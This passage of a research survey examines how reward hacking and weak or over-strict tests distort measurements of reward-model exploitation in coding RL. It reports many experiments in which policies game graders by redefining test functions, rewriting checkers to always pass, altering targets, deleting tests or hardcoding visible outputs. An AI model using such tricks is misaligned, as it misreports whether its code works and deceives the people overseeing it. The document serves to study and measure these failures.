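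Using a policy trained on tests as the yardstick in a reward model study can make the reward model look worse than it is. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) divided the improvement in gold score from training on a proxy by the improvement from training on the gold itself. The gold in that study was another learned model. If tests were the gold, the policy in the denominator would have the strongest incentive to hack. Suppose both policies start at 0.30, and the one trained on the reward model reaches 0.45 without hacking. The one trained on the tests reaches a true score of 0.50, plus an h of 0.25, for a recorded score of 0.75. The recorded ratio is 0.15/0.45, or 33%, although the reward model delivered 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the true improvement.

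### When the effect is negligible

Frequent hacking need not produce a large h. *X-Coder* (2026), which describes a model trained for competitive programming, reports a manual inspection of 700 of the model's answers. Sixty (8.6%) showed signs of hacking. Of those, 56 hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and four gave a constant or similarly crude guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the one that passed contained a correct general algorithm. The hacks added nothing to h because the answers were scored on the hidden tests, not on the samples the model had memorized.

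Tampering with a verifier does not always distort the measurement. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, Google's Gemini deleted the test file in six cases, but its solution was correct each time.

The Qwen Team had already removed some known leaks from its training environments, for instance by deleting later commits that might reveal the fix. Agents still interfered with the code that runs the tests in 8.25% of attempts. Of those attempts, 41.5% passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts, so at most 3.4% of all attempts were undeserved passes from this kind of tampering. Agents may tamper mainly on tasks they can't solve, so they might have passed even less often without it.

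Whether 3.4 points matters depends on the result. It is slightly more than the three-point advantage Shum and colleagues found for their mixed reward, for example. Nothing suggests that hacking produced that advantage, but a difference of this size is only as reliable as the evidence that h was the same in both runs.

### How optimization and countermeasures change both errors

When the reward combines the reward model's score with the verifier's result, a program that fools both gets the highest reward, so further training can increase both errors together. Suppose P rises from 0.60 to 0.80, T falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and h rises from 0 to 0.30. The true gap, P − T, quadruples from 0.10 to 0.40. But G, which equals T + h, rises from 0.50 to 0.70, so the reported gap, P − G, stays at 0.10.

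Moya and colleagues give a condition for the hacked share to grow when a policy trains on the verifier's reward. (They call any wrong answer that passes a hack.) Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make hacks, correct answers and failing answers more likely. The share q of passing answers that are hacks grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

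The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over failing ones also favor hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case ordinary learning works against hacking. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because hacks that are already common contribute more to each update. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself, although the directions change during training and growth may stop. A reward model that gives hacks high scores would further encourage hacking, an effect this condition omits.

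Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed two such errors outside programming. They trained policies to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, which lists the criteria for that question. A panel of three stronger models applied the same rubric as a reference. When a weak model graded the medical answers, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end, weighted by importance.

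When the grader was strong, its scores stayed close to the panel's, so a study that compared only those two would have reported little exploitation. But judges who rated the answers without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one, whose answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant. The policy had exploited the rubric, which the grader and the panel shared. The judges without the rubric were also language models, so their preference is evidence of a decline but not an exact measurement of it.

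Countermeasures can also change both errors. When the Qwen Team penalized flagged shortcuts during training, the average share of flagged passes on three benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share of unflagged passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the better policy has the lower recorded gold score.

Suppose a reward model accepts 80% of the submissions from each policy, and the correct submissions are exactly the unflagged passes. The reported gap then grows from 11 to 19 points, while the real gap shrinks from 40 to 19. Researchers who relied on the tests would conclude that the penalty had made exploitation worse. In practice, some flagged passes are correct, so the real gap would start below 40.

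A countermeasure can also change the measurement without changing the policy much. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing, and training reward on those tasks fell by 13 points. But the reward fell by about as much when they applied the new tests to patches from a policy trained without them, and scores on separate benchmarks didn't detectably change. Gaps measured before and after such a change are comparable only if the same tests grade both policies.

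### Confounding or measurement error

In epidemiology, "confounding" has a narrower meaning than in everyday research use. Luijendijk, Page and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing risk of bias*, describe it as bias from a common cause. For example, the severity of a disease may affect both which drug a doctor prescribes and whether the patient dies. Systematic measurement error, by contrast, can occur when the treatment influences how someone records the outcome, as when an assessor who expects a new drug to work reports a better result.

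Verifier hacking is usually a form of measurement error. The treatment is optimization against the reward model, and the outcome is true correctness. Optimization changes the policy so that more of its incorrect answers pass the tests. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls such an error "directed", because one variable influences the measurement of another. It calls errors "correlated" when they share a cause, and faulty test labels used to train a reward model would be such a cause. Verifier hacking is a "confound" only in the looser sense that two processes affect the same number and can't be separated using that number alone.

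Confounding in the strict sense can also occur. Suppose researchers give agents that can run commands more training than agents that can't, because their tasks take more steps. Access to commands then affects both the amount of optimization and the opportunity to tamper. Assigning training lengths at random would remove this bias, but it wouldn't prevent the measurement error that arises when a policy learns to hack during its assigned training. Medical researchers address that kind of error with blinding, so whoever records the outcome doesn't know which treatment the patient received. The closest equivalent in programming is to put the grader where the policy can't access it.

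## Wrong programs that pass weak tests without any hacking

Weak-test passes are wrong programs that pass without any hacking because no test catches their mistakes. They still occur when the grader is moved out of the policy's reach. They count toward h just as hacks do, so a large h is not evidence of hacking until researchers estimate how much of it comes from weak-test passes.

### Errors that repeat

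Much of the theory of faulty verifiers assumes random errors, where the verifier flips the correct verdict with some fixed probability. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO under this kind of noise. The outcome depends on the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If the difference is positive, wrong answers die out and noise mainly slows learning, but if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

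Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the test results while training an 8-billion-parameter policy on MBPP. Each time a task came up in training, they inverted all the test results for the whole group of answers with probability p. An inverted group pushes the policy in the wrong direction, so the average push is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times its normal strength. At p = 0.2, the average push is still in the right direction, at 60% of normal strength. Late in training, the policy scored within one point of the noise-free score of 0.890 at every error rate tested up to 20%, although the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of 2.9 points.

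Plesner and his co-authors redrew the errors at every encounter, and they caution that this doesn't model persistent blind spots. A missing test is a persistent blind spot, because a wrong program that gets past it once will pass every time the policy writes it. A missing test also can't fail a correct program, so the errors all go in one direction and don't average out with repetition.

Persistent errors can do far more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where software can compute the right answer, and deliberately added faults to the verifier. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", as well as correct answers. The policy learned to begin with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it ended with a lower true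 score than a run with a perfect verifier. When the accepted word was "python" instead, the policy learned to write something resembling Python code followed by an invented result, and its true score fell almost to zero.

How much harm a rewarded word or phrase did depended largely on how common it was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that appeared in worse answers led to collapse, while rare phrases that did so tended to disappear. The overall error rate was a poor predictor of harm. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it initially accepted fewer wrong answers.

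This can happen even if the policy never sees the tests or tries to game them. Training reinforces whatever passes, so it can increase h by amplifying ordinary mistakes. Growth in h is therefore not enough to show hacking either. But Egashira and colleagues chose the faults they studied by hand, and the faults in a real test suite may be harder to learn.

### Training on weak tests and on stronger ones

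In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of faults that nobody had planted. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the SWE-Gym audit.) Zhang trained two versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, changing only the tests that set the reward. One version used the original MBPP tests, about three per task. The other used the extra tests from MBPP+, an extension of MBPP with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both versions ran for 400 steps with the same five random seeds.

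Zhang then scored every policy with extra tests on 292 tasks outside the training set. Zhang had preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparisons before collecting the data. In one of these comparisons, the original tests would count as harmless on average if the policies trained on them fell behind by clearly less than 1.5 points.

The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained with the extra tests. On the held-out tasks they were 0.20 points behind, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Both groups had improved on the untrained model, so the near-tie was not due to a failure to learn. The extra reward came from easier grading. During training, 50.0% of the programs from the policies trained on the original tests passed both sets of tests, and 50.4% of the programs from the other group passed the extra tests.

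In training, 8.82% of the programs that the first version wrote passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Some of these disputed passes are deserved, because the extra tests contain mistakes too. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The expected answers come from a reference solution with a bug, so the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 when it should be 1.

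Zhang reviewed all 2,821 disputed passes using written rules for each task and confirmed 47.57% as wrong programs. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in a limited number of tasks. The first set of rules gave a share of 68.84%, which fell as Zhang recognized more faults in the extra tests. The remaining programs included some that were correct, some that failed only on invalid or ambiguous inputs, and some that were right but too slow.

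Multiplying Zhang's figures of 8.82% and 47.57% gives an h of about 4.2 points, not counting any errors that the extra tests also miss. A study that used the original MBPP tests as its gold for a policy like this one would understate the exploitation gap by about that much, even if the policy never hacked the tests.

However, the error would barely affect a study of how the gap grows, because it was present from the start and stayed about the same. Disputed programs made up 14.5% of passes in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no significant trend. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Wrong programs again made up a large share of disputed passes, at 45.37% and 62.78%. The disputed share of passes again did not grow, either with these models or in a further set of 800-step runs.

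Zhang also sampled programs from the three models before this training, on 11 tasks where disputed passes were common. Each task had a characteristic output that the extra tests rejected. On nine of the 11, this output made up at least as large a share of the disputed passes before training as after it. One of the two exceptions was a task to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter. The disputed programs for that task were correct, and the reference solution imposes a condition that is not in the task description.

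Zhang interprets these results as selection rather than learned exploitation, meaning that the models were already making the mistakes and the weak tests let some of them through. Other evidence fits this account. On the task with the most persistent disputed passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another. A policy that had learned a trick would probably have repeated it. A search for signs of deliberate hacking also found none.

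Training could have amplified the mistakes in some groups. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was disputed, so all the reinforcement went to disputed programs. But where correct and disputed programs passed together, they received the same reward, which gave GRPO no basis for favoring either.

The evidence that weak tests reward wrong code is stronger than the evidence that training never exploits them. Zhang studied models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks and makes no claims about larger models. With five seeds, the comparison could easily have missed a real held-out difference of 0.2 to 1.5 points. The 800-step Llama runs had a roughly 63% chance of missing a four-point rise, and they reused the same training tasks. The original experiment also gave a hint of harm, as the policies trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind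 on the 47 held-out tasks known to have weak tests. But Zhang made that comparison only after seeing the data, and the difference went the other way for the DeepSeek model.

### Tests for whole software projects

In larger benchmarks, an agent receives a description of a bug or a missing feature in a real software project and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. He then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs and compared their behavior.

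Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Some later papers quote a rate of about 28.6% for Sonnet 4, from the first version of the audit. Rajan lowered it to 22.4% after discovering that on three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the only passing patches were the reference fix itself. A patch that behaves differently can also be a valid alternative. The rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 if only differences on inputs mentioned in the task description count.

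Those figures show what the tests allow when a model tries to beat them, but not how often agents submit wrong patches in ordinary work. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had passed in ordinary use or been included in training data. The table shows these results alongside those of Zhang and colleagues, whose SWE-Gym figure comes from an untrained 9-billion-parameter model.

| Tasks or patches | What the auditors counted | Result |
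|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Rajan) | Tasks that a deliberate attack passed | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49 |
| R2E-Gym (Rajan) | Tasks that a deliberate attack passed | 2 to 4 of 16 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Rajan) | Tasks that a deliberate attack passed | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE (Rajan) | Tasks that a deliberate attack passed | 9 of 112 (8.0%) |
| DeepSWE leaderboard (Rajan) | Passing patches judged wrong | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |
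| SWE-smith training data (Rajan) | Rewarded patches judged wrong | 6.9% of 873 |
| R2E-Gym training data (Rajan) | Rewarded patches judged wrong | 5.4% of 485 |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data (Rajan) | Rewarded patches judged wrong | 2.3% of 384 |
| SWE-Gym (Zhang and colleagues) | Distinct passing patches with a confirmed error | 26.1% of 1,854 |

The two DeepSWE rows show why a count of vulnerable tasks can't be used in place of h. Deliberate attacks succeeded on 8.0% of tasks, but reviewers judged only 0.9% of the leading models' passing patches to be wrong. The SWE-Gym rate is much higher than Rajan's partly because the two audits used different rules. Zhang and colleagues counted any patch that two language models labelled incorrect and that demonstrably broke existing behavior. Rajan required a difference on something the task description mentions, followed by a review that could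 only dismiss cases. Both rules miss some errors. In SWE-Gym, another 37.3% of patches remained undetermined.

The wrong patches also have different causes. One patch in the SWE-smith data detects the random seeds used in the tests and returns answers from a prepared table, which is special-casing. Another loads only 400 of the 589 components it should, which looks more like an oversight. The 6.9% therefore doesn't measure either hacking or weak-test passes alone. Language models made all the final judgments behind it, and different reviewers' figures ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

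SWE-Gym provides some evidence, in a more realistic setting, about whether wrong patches that pass the tests become more common during training. Zhang and colleagues added tests to 143 tasks, and these tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the old ones. This share stayed level over 80 steps of training. The result agrees with the one from MBPP, but comes from a larger model working on real projects. However, the added tests miss most wrong patches.

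### Correct programs that fail

Test suites also reject correct programs, which raises f. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks in a widely used benchmark and repaired or removed 480. They classified each by its main problem:

- In 34 tasks, the tests missed part of the required change. One set of tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.
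- In 156 tasks, the tests demanded something that the instructions left out or contradicted. One demanded the name "Sample" where a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app".
- In 247 tasks, the grading code or the computing environment could fail a correct solution.

The other 43 tasks gave away part of the solution or had miscellaneous problems.

These counts don't prove that f exceeds h. The reviewers counted each task once, and many of the repairs were small changes to grading scripts. Over-strict tests are also easier to notice, because people investigate when a capable agent fails, while an undeserved pass looks like a real one. Rajan's 23 successful attacks were on the repaired benchmark.

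Optimization can change f as well. A SWE-Gym task asks for a warning that a feature will be discontinued but doesn't specify the wording, and its tests require the exact sentence from the original project. In one GRPO group, all eight patches added a warning. Two happened to reproduce the sentence and passed, while four failed only because of the wording. The update therefore reinforced that sentence. If a policy learns enough of these unstated requirements, f falls and G rises, even though no more programs are correct.

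A fall in f narrows the reported gap just as a rise in h does, so researchers might suspect hacking when the policy has only learned what the tests require. Egashira and co-authors created an extreme case with a verifier that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both soon recovered most of the lost reward, but only the second exploited a flaw in the verifier.

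Over-strict tests may affect learning more than weak ones. Zhang and colleagues replaced or repaired SWE-Gym tasks that had over-strict tests, keeping the overall difficulty the same. The resulting policies scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks. Adding tests to reject wrong patches brought no detectable gain, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores couldn't show whether the policy was producing fewer such patches.

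### Comparing with the untrained policy

A study of reward model exploitation can allow for weak tests by running the policy as it was before optimization on the same tasks, with the same tests and sampling settings. Researchers then apply the same check of correctness to both policies' passes. With subscript 0 for the untrained policy and 1 for the optimized one, the identity from the previous section gives

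change in (P − G) = change in (P − T) − (h₁ − h₀) + (f₁ − f₀).

If h₁ is no larger than h₀, as in Zhang's MBPP runs, weak tests don't hide any growth in exploitation. If h₁ is larger, the difference measures how much growth they hide, whatever its cause. To find the cause, researchers have to compare the wrong programs written by the trained and untrained policies. If the trained policy makes the same mistakes more often, that would suggest amplification. If its programs hard-code test inputs or interfere with grading, and the untrained policy's programs don't, that would suggest that it learned to hack.

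Researchers should report undeserved passes both as a share of all submissions (h) and as a share of passes (h/G), because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an untrained policy passes 30 of 100 tasks, five undeservedly, and the optimized policy passes 60, nine undeservedly. Then h rises from 5% to 9%, which hides four points of growth in the gap. But the undeserved share of passes falls from 17% to 15%, so a pass is slightly more likely to be deserved. In Zhang's 800-step Llama runs, by one estimate, disputed passes rose as a share of all programs but not as a share of passes.

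The comparison needs enough samples, especially on hard tasks. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests. That share predicted well which tasks would produce disputed passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But some tasks that looked sound had only a few passes to check, and four passes with no errors are still compatible with a true error rate of 60%. Programs written during training exposed weak tests in 74 tasks that had looked sound.

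A larger test suite alone is not a good enough correctness check. If Zhang had treated every disputed pass as wrong, h would have been 8.8 points instead of 4.2. Errors in the check might cancel when researchers subtract one policy's rate from the other's, but only if the check is equally wrong for both policies.

"Untrained" here means only that the policy hasn't yet been through the study's own optimization. Any hacks it learned in earlier training would count toward h₀. The comparison would still show how much the new optimization added, but it couldn't rule out hacking as a cause of the starting errors.

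## Training experiments in which the policy can replace its own tests

Comparing a policy with its untrained version shows whether h has grown, but finding out why requires examining many wrong programs. Researchers can make the cause easier to identify by planting a loophole. They train a policy on tests that it can replace or bypass, and score its programs with protected tests that never affect the reward. If the protected tests are accurate, h is the share of programs that pass the first tests but fail the protected ones.

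### Redefining the test function

One team planted a loophole in problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The grader defines a function called run_tests(), which contains all the test cases, then loads the submission and calls run_tests(). In Python, a new definition of a function replaces any earlier one with the same name, so if the submission contains its own run_tests(), the grader calls that version instead. A version that only prints a message always passes. In the prompt, the team named the function but didn't say that the policy could redefine it. A researcher could easily create the same loophole by accident if they loaded the tests before the submission.

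The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard problems. A pass earned 3 points and correct formatting another 0.5. The team also ran the original tests on every answer but did not use the results in the reward. An answer counted as a hack only if it passed its own version of run_tests() and failed the original tests.

Before training, 0.09% of answers hacked the tests or tried to. The policy learned to exploit the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it was replacing the tests in nearly every answer. On 113 test problems, about 79% of the trained policy's answers were hacks, and another 14% were correct solutions that also replaced the tests. These figures average three training runs, with ten answers per problem. Policies trained without the loophole almost never hacked, so training on hard problems wasn't enough to cause hacking.

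Counting every answer that replaced the tests as a hack would overstate h by 14 points, because some of those answers also solved the problem. In some runs, these correct answers became rarer late in training and hacks took their place. Once an answer replaces the tests, also solving the problem adds no reward, so GRPO does not favor correct answers over hacks.

The policy might have misinterpreted the prompt as asking it to write run_tests(). To check, the team tried one prompt that explained how the function should report errors and another that made clear that defining run_tests() would override the evaluation. The policy learned to hack with both prompts, although the first lowered the hacking rate to about 21%. The team ran each variation only once.

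### What the open grader would have recorded

The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems. After training, at most 21% of the answers were correct. With only the open grader, the recorded pass rate after training would have been at least 79%, and about 93% if the correct answers also passed their own replacement tests.

The experiment didn't include a reward model, but suppose one had accepted 95% of the trained policy's answers. If the recorded pass rate was 93% and only 14% of the answers were correct, the reported gap, P − G, would be 2 points and the real gap, P − T, would be 81. A researcher would conclude that the reward model was almost perfectly calibrated to the tests.

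Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a similar environment with several models. They measured hacking on test problems where the policy could replace the tests, and correctness on problems where it couldn't.

| Model | Hacks, tests replaceable | Correct, tests protected | Correct after training without the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
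| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 14.0% | Not reported |

The first two numeric columns come from separate sets of answers, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give h. The last two columns show that training with the loophole also lowered true correctness. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the LeetCode problems after ordinary training and only 1.2% after training with the loophole. It could still program, solving 57.3% of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, compared with 68.2% after ordinary training. Much of the drop on LeetCode probably came from the model learning not to attempt the problems.

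Hu and colleagues found a similar split on difficult programming contest problems. In one set of runs, the prompt described their three pytest hacks. Over 500 training steps, the pass rate on the ordinary grader rose for all four models, but the rate on the stricter grader stayed near zero, so almost all of G was h. The prompts ranged from requesting the hacks to forbidding them. Forbidding them delayed and reduced hacking but didn't prevent it.

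### Hacking when honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang also followed how Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B learned to hack. Both models went through the same three phases in all five training runs:

1. For about the first ten steps, many answers replaced the tests but still failed. The policy wrote new tests with real checks, and its own solution couldn't pass them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems. It rarely succeeded.
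3. After about step 25, it returned to replacing the tests, now with print statements that couldn't fail. Successful hacks soon dominated.

Wu and Tang suspected that the policies returned to hacking because they earned so little reward from honest attempts. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never entered the third phase, while the weaker Llama model still did. They then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

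This follows from how GRPO compares answers within a group. Hacks get all the positive reinforcement when every honest answer in the group fails, but share it when some pass. The problem is therefore likely to be worst on hard tasks, where T is low and most of G can consist of hacks. Researchers often prefer hard tasks because they leave room for improvement, so they may be choosing the tasks where a loophole does the most damage.

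The first phase also shows why a low rate of successful hacks before training is poor reassurance. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected a large set of attempts by an untrained Qwen3-8B at programming contest problems. When the model could edit the tests, 16.3% of its attempts on the held-out problems contained a shortcut, nearly always a test edit. But only 2.2% of attempts used a shortcut, passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Many of the other shortcut attempts emptied the test file without submitting a solution. An early measurement would therefore give a small h, even though the policy was already attempting shortcuts that training could refine.

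### An exact check and a contaminated training set

The protected tests in these experiments can also miss errors, so they may accept some incorrect programs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an arithmetic game. The policy must combine several given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Software can check any answer exactly.

The policy edits two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and the other contains the function that checks the answer. The reward depends on whether the edited check passes. The researchers separately evaluate the answer against the original numbers and target, and never use this result in training. A wrong answer fails the original check, so it can pass only if the policy changed the problem or the check, which means that h consists entirely of verifier hacking here.

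In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. One trained policy couldn't find a solution, so it submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10, which equals 175, and changed the target to match. Another left the answer blank and rewrote the checking function to return True every time. Both hacks are tampering. Changing the target counts because it changes the expected answer.

Reinforcement learning alone produced hacking in only two of eight models. The other six improved at the game without cheating, though they could have. Khalifa and colleagues then added a common preliminary step, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable check. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked.

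After the imitation step, the models still hacked almost none of the problems, but several learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't hacked without the imitation step, reached a hacking rate of 96.3% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the hacks from the imitation data and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the policy solved about 78% of the problems. The few hacked examples, rather than the extra training, had therefore led the policy to hack.

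The examples also affected how the policies hacked. When Qwen2.5-7B hacked in that evaluation, it always rewrote the checking function, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. A search for one known kind of tampering could therefore catch every hack by one policy and none by another.

To find out how many bad examples it takes to induce hacking, the team trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models started hacking earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate eventually reached about 80% at every share. Qwen2.5-3B's leveled off at about 19% with the lowest share and around 50% with the two higher shares. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly ever hacked, even after the original imitation step.

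This makes the comparison with the untrained policy harder to interpret. A policy that has imitated hacked solutions can have an h₀ near zero and still learn to hack much faster than a policy that hasn't. If researchers used different starting policies with two reward models, they could mistake the effect of the policies' histories for a difference between the reward models. Filtering the imitation data with the same gameable tests doesn't remove successful hacks, because they pass those tests.

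Cheating can also carry over to tasks that offer different ways to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained policies on HumanEval, showing them a few tests and hiding the rest. Of Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, a language model classified 3% as cheating before any of this training and 38% after it. The policy had learned to rewrite a checking function in training, but on HumanEval it mostly cheated by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. People who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with the classifications.

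### Nearly perfect scores on one visible test

A policy can produce an equally large error without replacing its tests. In a smaller experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on MBPP tasks with one visible test each. The reward was 1 for passing that test, minus a small penalty for long programs. The remaining tests were hidden and didn't affect the reward. The policy couldn't edit any test, but it could write a program that passed only the visible one.

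The researchers trained ten policies for 120 steps, changing only the random seed, and evaluated each on 60 other tasks. In seven runs, the policy passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of the tasks but passed all the tests on only one of the 60 (1.7%). Two more policies collapsed and passed nothing. The researchers' rule labelled the last policy "alive and honest" because its two pass rates were close together. But it passed the visible test on only 8.3% of the tasks and all the tests on none, so a small gap between visible and hidden results can simply mean that the policy fails both.

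In a second set of ten runs, the researchers penalized programs that a monitor flagged as possible cheating. Eight of the ten resulting policies passed all the tests on 23% to 45% of the tasks. The unpenalized policies had learned only to pass the visible test, although the model could have learned to do much better.

Most of the study's experiments used Qwen3-8B on programming contest problems with read-only tests. After ordinary GRPO training, a language model judged that 82% to 91% of the programs that passed the visible tests were cheating, depending on the training settings. Only 3% to 6% of all attempts were honest programs that also passed the hidden tests. However, the prompt told the policy that a program could recognize the example inputs and print the expected outputs, so the cheating programs arguably followed the prompt. The study is therefore better evidence of how far visible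 and hidden test results can diverge than of how often a policy cheats against instructions.

Even before training, the prompt made a large difference when the tests were read-only. The model took shortcuts in about 22% of attempts when the prompt allowed them and in 0.9% when it didn't. The wording had much less effect on test editing. The model took shortcuts in 16.3% of attempts when the prompt included the phrase "by any means necessary" and in 19.5% after the researchers removed it. But both versions said that the only goal was to make the tests pass and that the model could edit both files, so neither clearly told it to leave the tests alone.

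### A testbed where hacking spread slowly

Loopholes don't always lead to widespread hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with a testbed called djinn, which contains about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own exploitable verifier, and a single secure verifier is used for comparison. The easiest exploit requires only a particular comment in the code. In a harder one, the verifier computes the expected answers from the same inputs it gives to the submission, so the submitted code can change those inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain enough hints to work out the exploits.

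The group trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the method. Unless prompted to look for exploits, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the difference between the exploitable and secure rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself.

Even that difference overstated the amount of hacking, because many of the programs that passed only the exploitable verifier were real attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the verifier's tests missed. EleutherAI later revised the problems to reduce such cases.

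The slow learning contrasts with the LeetCode experiment, where a smaller model from the same family found the loophole within about 100 steps. The number of exploits may explain much of the difference. In the LeetCode environment, the same few lines of code worked on every problem, so each success made the next more likely. With 26 kinds of exploit, a success on one problem often did not help the policy with the next. The LeetCode prompt may also have sped up learning by naming the function to replace. These explanations are untested, but they suggest that one loophole shared by all tasks is more dangerous than many different ones.

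Other models may also generalize more readily. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used about 25% and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5%. A study that tested only one of these models could badly misjudge the risk for the other.

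### What remains after the loophole closes

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether training a policy on sound tests after it has learned to hack removes its ability to hack or only the behavior. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming contest problems. The training reward came from an incomplete set of tests that was also open to three pytest hacks, and the gold score came from a complete set. Both gave partial credit for the share of tests passed.

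The training score rose to 0.86, while the gold score peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the training tests and less than 0.1 on the gold tests. The hacking rate eventually reached about 65%.

Beigi and colleagues dated frequent hacking to about step 164, but the gold score began to fall well before then. During that decline, the policy wrote more programs that did well on the training tests but passed only some of the gold tests. This suggests that training can make weak-test passes more common, which didn't happen in Zhang's MBPP runs. Beigi and colleagues used a larger model, harder problems and partial credit, any of which might explain the difference.

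At about step 180, when the policy hacked in 40% of its answers, the researchers made copies of it and continued training each copy with a different reward. In the copy rewarded with the gold score, the hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%.

To test whether the policy could still identify and explain hacks, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed it the same set of hacked programs. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether it would pass the training tests, and how it could pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the answers. The policy answered all three questions well for about 74% of the programs before the switch to the gold reward and about 73% afterwards, even though it had almost stopped hacking by then.

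After one copy of the policy had trained for 80 steps on the gold reward, the researchers gave it the original flawed tests again. Its hacking rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The policy had also received much more training by then, which may have helped it learn anything faster. Comparing it with a policy trained on the gold reward from the start and then given the flawed tests would show how much of the speed-up came from the earlier hacking.

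Closing only some of the loopholes was also ineffective. In three other copies, the researchers blocked two of the three hacks and left one available. Within 60 steps, the remaining hack appeared in 49% to 61% of answers, depending on the hack. Each of these rates was higher than the rate for all three hacks combined at the time of the switch. A developer who blocked the two most common hacks and measured only those would have thought h was disappearing while it was growing.

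Researchers studying reward models could be misled if the developer of their starting policy has already found and closed a loophole. The policy may hardly ever hack in tests run before the study. But if the study's own grader has a similar flaw, training that rewards a pass could bring hacking back within a few dozen steps, and the researchers might attribute the rise in G to better programming.

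### No learned reward model

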